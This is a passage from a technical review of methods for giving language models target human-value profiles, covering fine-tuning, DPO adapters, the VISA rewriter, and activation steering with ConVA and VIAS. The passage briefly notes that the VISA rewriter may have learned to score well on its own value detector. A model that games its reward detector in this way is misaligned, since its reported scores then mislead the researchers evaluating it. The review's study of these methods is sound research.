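Question answering uses almost the same prompt as the test, with the same instruction, six options and layout. The only real difference is that the training statement is an argument, while the test statement is a portrait of a person. A model trained this way has practiced the test's format thousands of times, whereas the prompted models had no practice. Kang and colleagues could not put a few sample answers in their prompts because the survey's 21 items don't supply answers for all 40 of the test's items.

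The full method lowers the error by 0.155 compared with the long prompt. The version trained only on question answering lowers it by 0.136, almost nine tenths as much. The version trained only on argument generation lowers it by 0.007, even though it uses the same arguments and target profile. Argument generation helps more when added to question answering, lowering the error by a further 0.019.

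Practice with the format can't fully explain the results. The training data contain no PVQ items, so a model that gives different ratings to different portraits must connect a description of a creative person with self-direction without explicit instruction. But the partial versions differ in more than format, because question answering supplies ratings on six levels and argument generation supplies only a yes or no. Kang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of argument generation to this difference, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of practice with the format.

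Scoring each model against the other 127 profiles would have helped show whether it had learned its own group's priorities. A model that matched other groups' profiles almost as well as its own would have learned only how to fill in the questionnaire and roughly how high to score.

### Arguments judged by people

In a second test, Kang and colleagues picked 40 of the profiles and two conclusions for each, then had the models take a stance and explain it in free text. The judges were ten graduate students who had learned Schwartz's theory. Three of them compared each pair of arguments, one from a fine-tuned model and one from LLaMA with the long prompt, and each chose the one that fitted the profile better or answered that they didn't know. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

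The full method won most often. The two partial versions won about equally often, but the one trained only on arguments lost more often, which is surprising because it was trained on exactly this kind of writing. The version trained only on ratings often tied because its arguments resembled the prompted model's. High questionnaire scores therefore did not lead to clearly different arguments, and the full method needed training on both tasks to produce them.

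The examples also show how hard such arguments are to judge. For the profile with tradition at 4.2, the full method produced the argument that assisted suicide should be a crime because taking a life is against the law. Kang and colleagues count this as a clear expression of tradition, but in Schwartz's theory obeying laws belongs to conformity, which scores only 2.9 in this profile. For a profile with power at 5.0, the method's argument about legalizing sex selection was based on a natural right of every individual. Kang and colleagues link this to stimulation, which scores 3.9, and concede that the prompted model's argument fitted power, which scores higher.

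The split between training and test data is another weakness. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept all arguments with the same conclusion in one set, so that a model could not be tested on a topic it had trained on. Kang and colleagues made their own split, using 80 percent of the data for training, and don't mention this precaution. Most of the dataset is 7,368 arguments about 71 topics, roughly 100 per topic, so a random split would put nearly every test topic in the training data too. The models may therefore have been reproducing suitable arguments from training more than predicting what a group would say about a new issue. When Kang and colleagues had the models predict people's opinions and everyday behavior, the advantage over prompting was smaller than on the questionnaire.

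### What later methods changed

Training one model per profile is impractical for a service with many users, because each new profile needs another round of training. Later researchers have mostly trained for single values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes training one LoRA adapter (the set of added matrices) per value on survey ratings, using three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A run takes about three hours on one GPU. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also train one adapter per value, but with preference pairs. A small fixed set of adapters covers all the values, but a whole profile still requires a way to combine them.

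*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes changing the weights only as a last resort. A researcher starts with a prompt and checks how far each of the ten values moves. For values that move too little, the researcher also tells the model how to reason, for example as a strict utilitarian. The researcher trains the model further only for values that still move too little.

In *VISA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the main model unchanged and train a separate one, based on Qwen3-4B, to rewrite the main model's answers. They do this partly because fine-tuning can have side effects. They found that training a model on mathematics, medicine or law shifted the values in its responses. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that even training toward positive values can make a model less safe.

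VISA works in three steps. A detector scores the ten Schwartz values in the original answer. A translator turns an instruction such as "make this more conservation-oriented" into a change for each value, and adding the changes to the original scores gives the target. The rewriter then produces a new answer to match. During training, it writes several versions of each answer and learns to favor those that earn more than the group's average reward, which is

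$$R = \left(\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{new}}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_{\text{target}}\rVert} + 1\right) + S_{\text{fact}}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the rewritten answer's value scores and the target, and equals 1 when the two lists are proportional. *S*<sub>fact</sub> measures whether the original and rewritten answers imply each other, so that the rewriter can't reach the target by inventing or dropping facts.

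The rewriter can follow any target profile without new training, which removes the main practical drawback of the Value Injection Method. But because its weights contain a general ability to follow profiles instead of one particular profile, somebody must supply the target with each request, as with prompting.

Training modestly improved Qwen3-4B's cosine similarity to the target values, from 0.67 to 0.71. Prompted Gemini-3-Pro did better, at 0.75 to 0.76, but with a detailed prompt its factual consistency fell to 0.49, compared with 0.87 for VISA. GPT-4o-mini reached a factual consistency of 0.84 with a simple prompt, so high consistency does not require special training. A rewriter can also score well on consistency by changing very little.

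Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness to NMSE. It compares only the relative sizes of the scores, so an answer that expresses every value four times as strongly as requested still gets a perfect 1. The detector that supplies the value reward was trained on GPT-4o's labels, and the rewriter may partly have learned to score well on that detector. As a separate check, Chen and colleagues asked people to compare the rewrites, and VISA won 57 percent of the comparisons.

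## What does preference optimization add to a prompt?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on answers it should give, while preference optimization also uses answers it should avoid. This suits values because a value is easiest to recognize when someone has to give something up for it. For example, advice to leave a secure job for an uncertain adventure expresses stimulation more clearly when paired with advice to stay.

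### How DPO learns from a pair

Developers used to train language models on preferences in two stages. They first trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Then they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss function.

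They started from a known result about the second stage. For a given reward *r*, the model that best balances the reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to request *x*, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

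$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the request, so it cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. The comparison then depends only on how much more probable each answer has become since training began. The language model's own probabilities therefore define a reward, and nobody has to train a separate reward model.

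Rafailov and colleagues put this reward into the formula for pairwise comparisons that Kim and colleagues also used to place texts on a scale. Let π<sub>θ</sub> be the model in training, and let *g*(*y*) = log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) be the gain of answer *y*, the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become. If *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, DPO minimizes the average over all pairs of

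$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At the start, the model is identical to the original, both gains are 0, and σ is 0.5. Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The steps are larger for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

A smaller β lets the model move further from its original behavior. For σ to reach 0.9, the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one must grow by a factor of 9<sup>1/β</sup>, which is 81 when β is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. Over a hundred words, the larger factor requires a gain of only about 25 percent per word.

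The first formula also suggests why some values should be harder to train than others. The reward multiplies the original probabilities, so an answer that was rare can stay fairly rare. Suppose training multiplies the odds that a model recommends the ambitious option by 5. A model that recommended it 60 percent of the time before training would now do so 88 percent of the time, but one that started at 10 percent would reach only 36 percent.

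### Pairs that differ in values

DPO can only teach a model differences that exist between the preferred and rejected answers in its training data. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on political topics through the stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on chat conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO on a popular general-purpose preference dataset then changed the stances on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 13 points. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets differ mostly in style and length and usually take similar stances.

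The researchers then generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs strongly amplified stances the model already leaned toward. When the preferred answers went against its leaning, the model moved only part of the way toward them, as the arithmetic above would suggest. But these were stances on issues, and people can hold the same stance because of quite different values.

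To build pairs for a Schwartz value, a researcher needs to know which values each answer expresses. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early dataset with these labels. It contains 2,500 provocative questions with two model answers each. Each answer has ten labels, one per basic value: +1 if the answer supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. The paper calls this list a value vector, but it is unrelated to the directions used in activation steering. GPT-4 labeled each answer with five different prompts, and a majority vote determined the final label. People trained in psychology corrected the cases where the five results disagreed most.

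Preference pairs confound values with safety when one answer is plainly wrong. For example, one question asks how much hitmen cost. The first answer warns that hiring one is illegal and offers help, and is scored +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The second lists prices, and is scored +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. The pair could be used to train conformity by preferring the first answer, or achievement by preferring the second, but training on the second would also teach the model to help with murder.

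Yao and colleagues proposed training a model to bring the labels of its answers closer to a target list, which could come from the European Social Survey or from one user's questionnaire. They didn't carry out this training in the 2023 paper, but they did train a model to predict the labels, and the best version predicted 83 percent of them correctly. The labels are −1, 0 or +1, so they can't show that one supported value matters more than another, and most answers don't relate to most values. A target with ten graded priorities would therefore be far from almost any single answer.

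### Scenarios in which both sides are defensible

Poole and Jahanbakhsh dealt with both problems. They had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values from different higher-order groups conflict, with up to a dozen for each of 132 value pairs. Each request comes with two short answers, one for each value. Three model judges, one of which had also helped write the requests, checked that both answers were reasonable and labeled all nineteen values in each answer as absent (0), partly present (0.5) or clearly present (1).

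In one scenario, someone has won a fully funded six-month residency to document the lives of street vendors, but three older neighbors depend on this person for medication deliveries and a sister needs help with newborn twins. A preference pair for achievement would label the advice to take the residency as preferred and the advice to stay as rejected, while a pair for caring would swap the labels.

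Such conflicts occur in practice, but rarely. Poole and Jahanbakhsh classified 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and found 92 requests for personal advice. Of these, 23 centered on two values from different higher-order groups.

Each value had its own LoRA adapter, trained with DPO on about 137 pairs of answers in which one answer clearly expressed the value and the other did not. The rejected answer usually argues for a rival value. An adapter for achievement therefore learns both to favor achievement and to argue against its rival, which is often care for others.

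The first adapters were trained on short examples, so they gave very short replies that ignored the trade-offs in the request. GPT-4o then expanded the examples into full pieces of advice. The adapters have rank 16, twice that of Kang and colleagues' adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report β, so it is hard to know how strongly training pushed the model toward the preferred replies.

### Choosing which values to target

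The target profiles come from 959 Americans who completed the 57-item PVQ. Poole and Jahanbakhsh selected 152 of them, eight for each value that can rank first in a profile, and chose people who differed as much as possible. This overrepresents unusual profiles, so the results do not describe the average American.

A request involves only some of a user's values, so the system chooses two. A language model first rates the relevance of each value to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies the user's centered score *u* by the relevance *r*:

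$$s_v=u_v\times r_v$$

The two values with the highest products become the targets. Here is how this could work for the residency, with an invented user:

| Value | User's centered score | Relevance to the request | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (action) | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Achievement | +1.4 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| Benevolence (caring) | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The prompt targets self-direction and achievement. It puts self-direction first because the request is more directly about independence, although the user cares more about achievement in general. Caring is just as relevant, but the user ranks it below average, so the prompt lists it as a lower priority. It can list up to two such values. The prompt also defines all the values it mentions and tells the model not to name them in its answer.

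The formula gives an irrelevant value a product of 0, which is higher than the product of any relevant value that the user ranks below average. If a request involved only values that this user ranks below average, such as caring, the two highest products would belong to irrelevant values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't describe a rule for this case.

The adapters receive less information than the prompt. The system adds the adapters for self-direction and achievement to the model, but it has no adapter to lower caring. Any effect on caring has to come from the rejected answers in the training pairs.

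### What the combination achieved

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Each of the 152 profiles was paired with 132 scenarios that had not appeared in training, for 20,064 answers per method. All prompts asked for a clear recommendation in two to four sentences. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each of the nineteen values, and a second judge rated the answer's logic from 1 to 5, where 3 is adequate and 4 is strong.

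| Method | Rank correlation (ρ) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.131 | 0.176 | 3.995 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.953 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.637 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.811 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.336 | 0.151 | 3.460 |
| LoRA-DPO alone | 0.377 | 0.139 | 3.699 |
| Activation steering + selected values | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.163 |
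| LoRA-DPO + selected values | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.410 |

A user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity barely helped. The full profile of nineteen values helped more, and the selected values helped most, although they contain less information about the user than the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to the model's focus, since a model given all nineteen values can overlook the relevant ones.

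Another of their tests complicates this explanation. When they removed the lower-priority values from the selective prompt, leaving only the two targets, the correlation on a smaller set of answers fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. To beat the full profile, the prompt therefore had to include both the user's two most important relevant values and what the user would give up for them.

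DPO alone did no better than the selective prompt. This is still a respectable result, because the adapters receive only the names of the two targets, and a prompt with the same information reached only about 0.3. But a prompt takes seconds to write, while the adapters required a dataset, a set of model judges and a training run for every value. On this evidence, there is little reason to use DPO instead of a good prompt.

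Together, the prompt and DPO raised the correlation by 0.391 over the base model, compared with 0.241 for the prompt alone and 0.246 for DPO alone. The combined gain was about four fifths of the sum of the two separate gains, so each method contributed much that the other did not. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that the two signals are complementary and can together move a model further from its default preferences.

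Poole and Jahanbakhsh also measured the overlap between the user's most important relevant value and the most prominent value in the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combination raised the average from 0.22 to 0.41, so even with the best method, answers often emphasized the wrong value most.

### How much of the gain can be trusted?

The comparison favors DPO in some ways. The test scenarios were new, but they were generated by the same procedure and for the same 132 pairs of values as the training scenarios. The adapters had therefore been trained on very similar material, while the prompted model had not. GPT-4o also wrote the full-length answers used in training, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model of the same family, scored the results. An adapter may have learned GPT-4o's way of expressing a value, which GPT-4o-mini would identify easily.

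Human ratings could settle this, but people rated the expressed values only in answers from the base model and the selective prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left the trained models out of this rating task so that changes in style would not influence the raters. The evidence for the improvement from 0.372 to 0.522 therefore comes entirely from an LLM judge.

The relevance ratings are also shared. They determine both which values the prompt mentions and which count toward the correlation. If they omit a value that matters in a scenario, the prompt omits it too, and the score does not reflect the omission.

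The experiment also doesn't show that the gain depends on preference optimization. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't train adapters on the preferred answers alone, so ordinary fine-tuning might have worked just as well. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* provides some evidence for this. In that paper, supervised fine-tuning on survey ratings shifted three models' moral judgments in the intended direction, while DPO based on the same survey statements had little effect or the wrong effect.

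### The cost in reasoning

The logic score fell from 3.995 for the base model to 3.410 for the model with both the prompt and DPO. The prompt alone lowered the score by 0.18 points and DPO alone by 0.30, so the combined drop of 0.59 was slightly larger than the sum of the separate drops. The combined gain in correlation, however, was smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

People were less critical. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 52 participants rate 299 of the answers with the same instructions as the judge:

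| Method | Human rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| LoRA-DPO + selected values | 3.88 | 3.41 |

The judge and the human raters ranked the methods in the same order, but the human ratings fell by only 0.22 points. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge partly treats unwelcome values as bad reasoning, even though its instructions forbid this. With the selective prompt alone, answers aimed at personal values such as achievement scored 3.68, and those aimed at social values such as caring scored 3.86.

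This explanation is plausible but not the only one. Many scenarios involve an obligation to someone else, and advice to pursue one's own success may actually pass over that obligation too quickly. The human ratings can't settle the question because people hardly agreed with one another. Their weighted kappa was 0.10, barely above chance, and the kappa between people and the judge was 0.21. The ratings are informative when averaged over many answers but give little information about any single answer.

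### Other models

Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, and ran the prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model from the same year. The table shows the rank correlations:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
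| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |
| LoRA-DPO alone | 0.377 | 0.249 | Not tested |
| LoRA-DPO + selected values | 0.522 | 0.593 | Not tested |

Using selected values worked better than using the full profile on all three models, and it needs no training. This is the study's best-supported result. The Gemini test also avoids having GPT models judge material from their own family.

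The evidence for DPO is weaker. The replication on Gemini covers only prompts because the model's weights are not public. On Qwen3-8B, DPO alone did much worse than the selective prompt, and adding it to the prompt raised the correlation by 0.05, compared with 0.15 on Llama. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen3-8B follows instructions more readily, which leaves less for training to add. If that is right, DPO may matter less as models improve, although two 8B models are too few to establish a trend.

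Prompting also lowered Qwen3-8B's logic score, from 4.07 to 3.49 with the selected values and to 2.90 with the full profile, the lowest score of any prompt on any model. Prompting combined with DPO scored 3.30.

### Adding adapters for conflicting values

When a request has two targets, the system adds the matrices of both adapters to the original weights:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that adding the adapters together treats the two values as independent. For neighbors on the value circle, such as self-direction and stimulation, the adapters will mostly have compatible effects. But a user may care about both achievement and caring, and both would be targets in the residency scenario. One adapter was trained to favor taking the residency and the other to favor staying. Their effects may partly cancel, or the combination may have effects that neither adapter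 has on its own.

In every training pair one value wins outright, so neither adapter has learned to weigh the two for such a user, or to advise someone who would take the residency only after finding a replacement for the medication deliveries. The sum also doesn't account for how strong a priority is. A user who scores +0.3 on achievement gets the same adapter as one who scores +2, as long as achievement is one of the two targets. Poole and Jahanbakhsh propose that later systems could give each adapter its own weight or adjust the weights to the request.

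## Can values be set by changing the model's activations?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system adds every adapter at full strength, whereas activation steering has an adjustable strength built in.

### How to build a value vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, this list has 3,584 numbers. Steering is based on the assumption that a concept such as security corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these lists.

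Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, computed such a direction for each of the ten basic values. They collected the model's answers to real user queries, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into those that expressed a value and those that did not. For each answer *r*, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens, which gives $\bar{\mathbf a}(r)$. If *E* is the set of answers that express the value and *U* the set of those that don't, the value vector is the difference between the two averages:

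$$\mathbf v=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r\in E}\bar{\mathbf a}(r)\;-\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{r\in U}\bar{\mathbf a}(r)$$

To steer the model, they add this vector to the activations $\mathbf a_t$ of every token *t* at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

$$\mathbf a_t^{*}=\mathbf a_t+\alpha\,\mathbf v$$

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, the first higher in texts about safety and the second higher in texts about computers. If answers that express security average (4, 3) and other answers average (1, 3), the value vector is the difference, (3, 0). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 moves a token at (1, 5) to (2.5, 5). A strength of 1 moves the token to (4, 5), so its first number matches the average for security answers and its second is unchanged. A strength of 4 moves it to (13, 5), far outside the range that the later layers normally receive.

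### Why strength is limited

Han and colleagues found that scores on the PVQ rose with the strength, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell. They used the highest strength that lowered the MMLU score by less than 5 points, which was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. With vectors from answers to unprompted queries, the PVQ score for the target value rose by an average of 1.9 points on the six-point scale, or 37 percent of its range. When the model answered the questionnaire in free text and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, the score rose by only 1.0 point, or 10 percent of the range. Han and colleagues chose the strength and the layer using PVQ scores, which favors the first result.

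Poole and Jahanbakhsh set the limit differently. They tried several strengths and layers on 132 scenarios and picked the combination with the highest total of two equally weighted scores. The first was the logic rating, and the second was how much more the target values rose than the opposing values, relative to the unsteered model. They chose a strength of 1, but they didn't necessarily steer more gently than Han and colleagues, because the size of the change also depends on the length of the vector.

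The limit may be lower for values that a model rarely expresses. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that when two models were steered toward different types of question, fluency and formatting broke down at lower strengths for some types, possibly because the unsteered models seldom produced such questions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results fit this pattern. When they combined steering with a prompt, answers aimed at personal values such as achievement averaged 2.78 for logic, below the "adequate" level of 3, although their judge may have lowered the scores because of the values rather than the logic.

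### ConVA: matched texts and the smallest sufficient change

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) developed ConVA to address two weaknesses of the simple recipe. That recipe's vector can capture the topic of the example texts along with the value, and its fixed strength is too high for some tokens and too low for others.

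The first weakness appeared when GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences that promote security and 100 that resist it. Finance and digital technology came up often in the first set but rarely in the second, and the two sets shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent words. In the two-number model, this would be like security answers averaging (4, 5) and other answers (1, 3). The vector would be (3, 2), and steering toward security would also push every answer toward computers.

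Jin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write the positive texts first, then rewrite each one so that the person in it acted in the opposite way, while keeping the situation and sentence structure as similar as possible. The two sets now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and the words found only in the positive texts were ones like "safe" and "secure". A hundred pairs per value were enough for steering, and they worked better than the unmatched texts.

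ConVA does not subtract averages. It trains a simple classifier at each layer to tell the positive texts from the negative ones by their activations **e**:

$$P(\mathbf e)=\sigma(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf e+b)$$

The value vector **v** is **w** scaled to a length of 1, the direction in which this probability rises fastest. Jin and colleagues then look for the smallest multiple ε of **v** that raises the probability to a chosen threshold *P*<sub>0</sub>. Setting *P*(**e** + ε**v**) equal to *P*<sub>0</sub> and solving for ε gives

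$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0)-\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf e-b}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}$$

If the probability is already at or above the threshold, ε is 0. In the two-number model, let **w** be (2, 0), *b* be −5 and the threshold be 0.9:

| Activations before | Probability before | Change ε | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 0.05 | 2.6 | (3.6, 5) |
| (3, 5) | 0.73 | 0.6 | (3.6, 5) |
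| (4, 5) | 0.95 | 0 | (4, 5) |

ConVA repeats this calculation for every token, at every layer where the classifier is more than 90 percent accurate. It skips the last five layers, where steering made the text less fluent.

Even the smallest sufficient change makes the model's answers much worse when a request is unrelated to the value. On four MMLU subjects, including astronomy and jurisprudence, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 47.6 percent of questions correctly without steering and 27.2 percent with it. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. ConVA therefore adds a gate, a separate classifier that estimates whether the request involves the target value and switches steering off if it does not. With the gate, the score recovered to 45.5 percent.

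The gate protects the model's ability by leaving most unrelated requests unsteered. It doesn't protect that ability on requests that involve the value, and Jin and colleagues don't test how well the model reasons on those. Their fluency measure covers only grammar.

### How well ConVA controls a value

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 100 questions for each of the ten values. Each question asks for a choice, such as whether someone should spend a bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for a child's education. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer favored the option that fits the value. They compared their method with a prompt, steering with a difference of averages at a fixed strength, and LoRA fine-tuning on Yao and colleagues' FULCRA dataset.

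On Llama-2-7B-chat, Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6 percent in control success, with at least 97 percent of answers fluent for every value. Three people also rated 100 of the test questions, and their average ratings were as follows:

| Method | Answers that favor the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 38% | 100% |
| Steering at a fixed strength | 49% | 86% |
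| ConVA | 83% | 100% |

Human raters and GPT-4o agreed on 94 percent of the judgments about control. ConVA also beat the strongest baseline on newer models, with average gains of 14 to 41 percent on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters). Control was weaker for power than for other values.

The methods compared with ConVA could have been stronger. The prompt contains only a statement that the model has "a high level of" the value, a definition of the value and the question. It includes no instruction to make a decision, and Llama 2 tends to answer such questions with a list of pros and cons, which counts as a failure. Part of ConVA's advantage may therefore come from making the model take a side at all. The fine-tuned model was trained on provocative safety questions, which are a poor match for test questions about vacations and careers.

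ConVA worked almost as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. This is useful to a developer who wants a disposition that users can't talk the model out of. But ConVA still needs tuning by hand. Jin and colleagues set both thresholds separately for each value, and the gate's threshold ranges from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement.

### Several vectors at once

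ConVA steers toward one value at a time. Jin and colleagues' first attempts suggest that existing methods of combining concepts can't make a text express several values at specified weights.

The simplest way to combine values is to add their vectors. Poole and Jahanbakhsh added two, and found that adding more tended to dilute each vector's effect and make the text less coherent. As with adapters, opposed values may also partly cancel each other out.

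A different problem arises if the vectors for different values are nearly the same. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 21 workplace values, such as privacy, innovation and integrity, taken from a taxonomy for organizations rather than from Schwartz. Each test scenario involves several of the values, and the model should comply with all of them. A straightforward way to build the vectors is to contrast answers that uphold all of a scenario's values with answers that violate them all. A scenario that involves both privacy and integrity then contributes the same pair of answers to both vectors. The average cosine similarity between the 21 vectors built this way was 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of only 20 degrees, so the vectors mostly represented compliance in general.

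VIAS, short for Value-Isolating Activation Steering, changes the pairs. One prompt lists all the values that a scenario involves, and a second prompt leaves out one of them, *V*. A judge model keeps the pair only if the first answer complies with *V*, the second does not, and both comply with at least half of the other values. The vector for *V* is the average difference in activations across these pairs:

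$$\mathbf d_V=\mathbb E_s\big[\mathbf a_{\text{full}}(s)-\mathbf a_{\setminus V}(s)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf a_{\text{full}}(s)$ comes from the answer to scenario *s* with the full list, and $\mathbf a_{\setminus V}(s)$ from the answer with *V* removed from the list. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, between 384 and 803 passed. The average overlap, measured as absolute cosine, dropped to about 0.1 on Qwen and Mistral, but only to 0.45 on Phi.

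Mittal and colleagues tested the method on 800 scenarios. The table shows the percentage in which an answer complied with every relevant value:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Prompt that lists the values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 63.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Steering, all-values pairs | 60.4 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
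| Steering, VIAS pairs | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| All-values pairs + prompt | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| VIAS pairs + prompt | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

VIAS combined with the prompt did best on all three models. Its advantage over the prompt alone was statistically significant only on Phi, where it depended on the choice of layer. At high steering strengths the answers deteriorated, and compliance on Mistral dropped to 36.4 percent.

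Less overlap between the vectors did not give separate control over each value. Mittal and colleagues steered toward one value at a time and compared the change in that value with the average size of the changes in the others. On Qwen and Mistral, compliance with the target value fell on average. On Phi it rose, but by less than half the average size of the other changes. The results in the table come from a single vector, averaged over all the pairs and used to steer every scenario, so they don't rely on separate control. A version that used only the vectors for each scenario's own values, with a different weighting, scored slightly lower on all three models.

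A Schwartz profile is harder to produce than a high score on the workplace test. A model scores higher on that test by expressing more of every relevant value, whereas a profile includes opposed values, some of which must be low. Subtracting a vector may not lower them. When Mittal and colleagues subtracted all-values vectors to make answers less compliant, only Mistral showed a clear effect, while Qwen and Phi stayed close to their baselines.

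### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

Steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface usually do not provide.

Steering takes little compute once the example texts exist. Jin and colleagues computed a value vector in under 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, while fine-tuning for one value took up to 10 hours on a much more powerful card. But finding a good layer and strength takes more compute. Mittal and colleagues' original study used about 150 GPU-hours, mostly for judging answers.

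A developer can turn steering off or change its strength from one request to the next. Prompts and LoRA adapters are also easy to remove, so reversibility is an advantage mainly over fine-tuning that overwrites the weights.

Prompts work better than steering when the target is specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on personality, sentiment and style, at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest level asks for a trait such as autonomy, the middle level for a way of expressing it, and the narrowest for a specific word. The score, from 0 to 4, combines success with fluency and following the user's request. On Gemma 2 9B, prompts scored around 3 at all three levels. Steering with a difference of averages scored 2.76 at the broadest level and 0.07 at the narrowest. A vector trained for steering did better, but still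 fell from 2.94 to 1.72.

Raising a single Schwartz value resembles the broadest level, where steering nearly matched prompts. For personality traits at that level, steering did slightly better than a prompt without examples. A full profile is more detailed, though it doesn't specify exact words, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how well steering can produce one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested value profiles directly, and steering alone did slightly worse than the selective prompt on both rank correlation and logic.

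## Do prompted and trained-in values work the same way inside the model?

A model may favor security in an answer because it was prompted to, or because training gave it that tendency. Researchers have studied both cases. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) uses prompts that describe values to find value-related neurons, while Jin and colleagues built their value vectors without such prompts. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that they produce overlapping but different value vectors.

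### One set of queries, two vectors

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations that related to Schwartz's values. The model answered them with the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) left empty, and again with a system prompt that defined a particular value and told the model to prioritize it. The researchers drew each value prompt at random from 500 versions so that the results would not depend on one wording.

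GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 91.5 percent of a 300-item sample. Subtracting the average activations as before produced a separate value vector for each condition. Han and colleagues call the values expressed with an empty system prompt "intrinsic", but "unprompted" is more literal.

The prompted vector is the difference in activations between prompted answers that express the value and prompted answers that don't. Both groups had a value prompt, so any constant effect of the prompt on the activations cancels out in the subtraction. Because the prompt asked for the value, the vector also separates answers that followed the instruction from answers that didn't.

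Without a prompt, whether an answer expresses a value depends more on the query. In one pair of examples for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is about getting a higher salary, and the other is about separating self-worth from productivity. The unprompted vector may therefore partly represent topics, a problem that Jin and colleagues tried to avoid by using matched texts.

### Splitting the vectors

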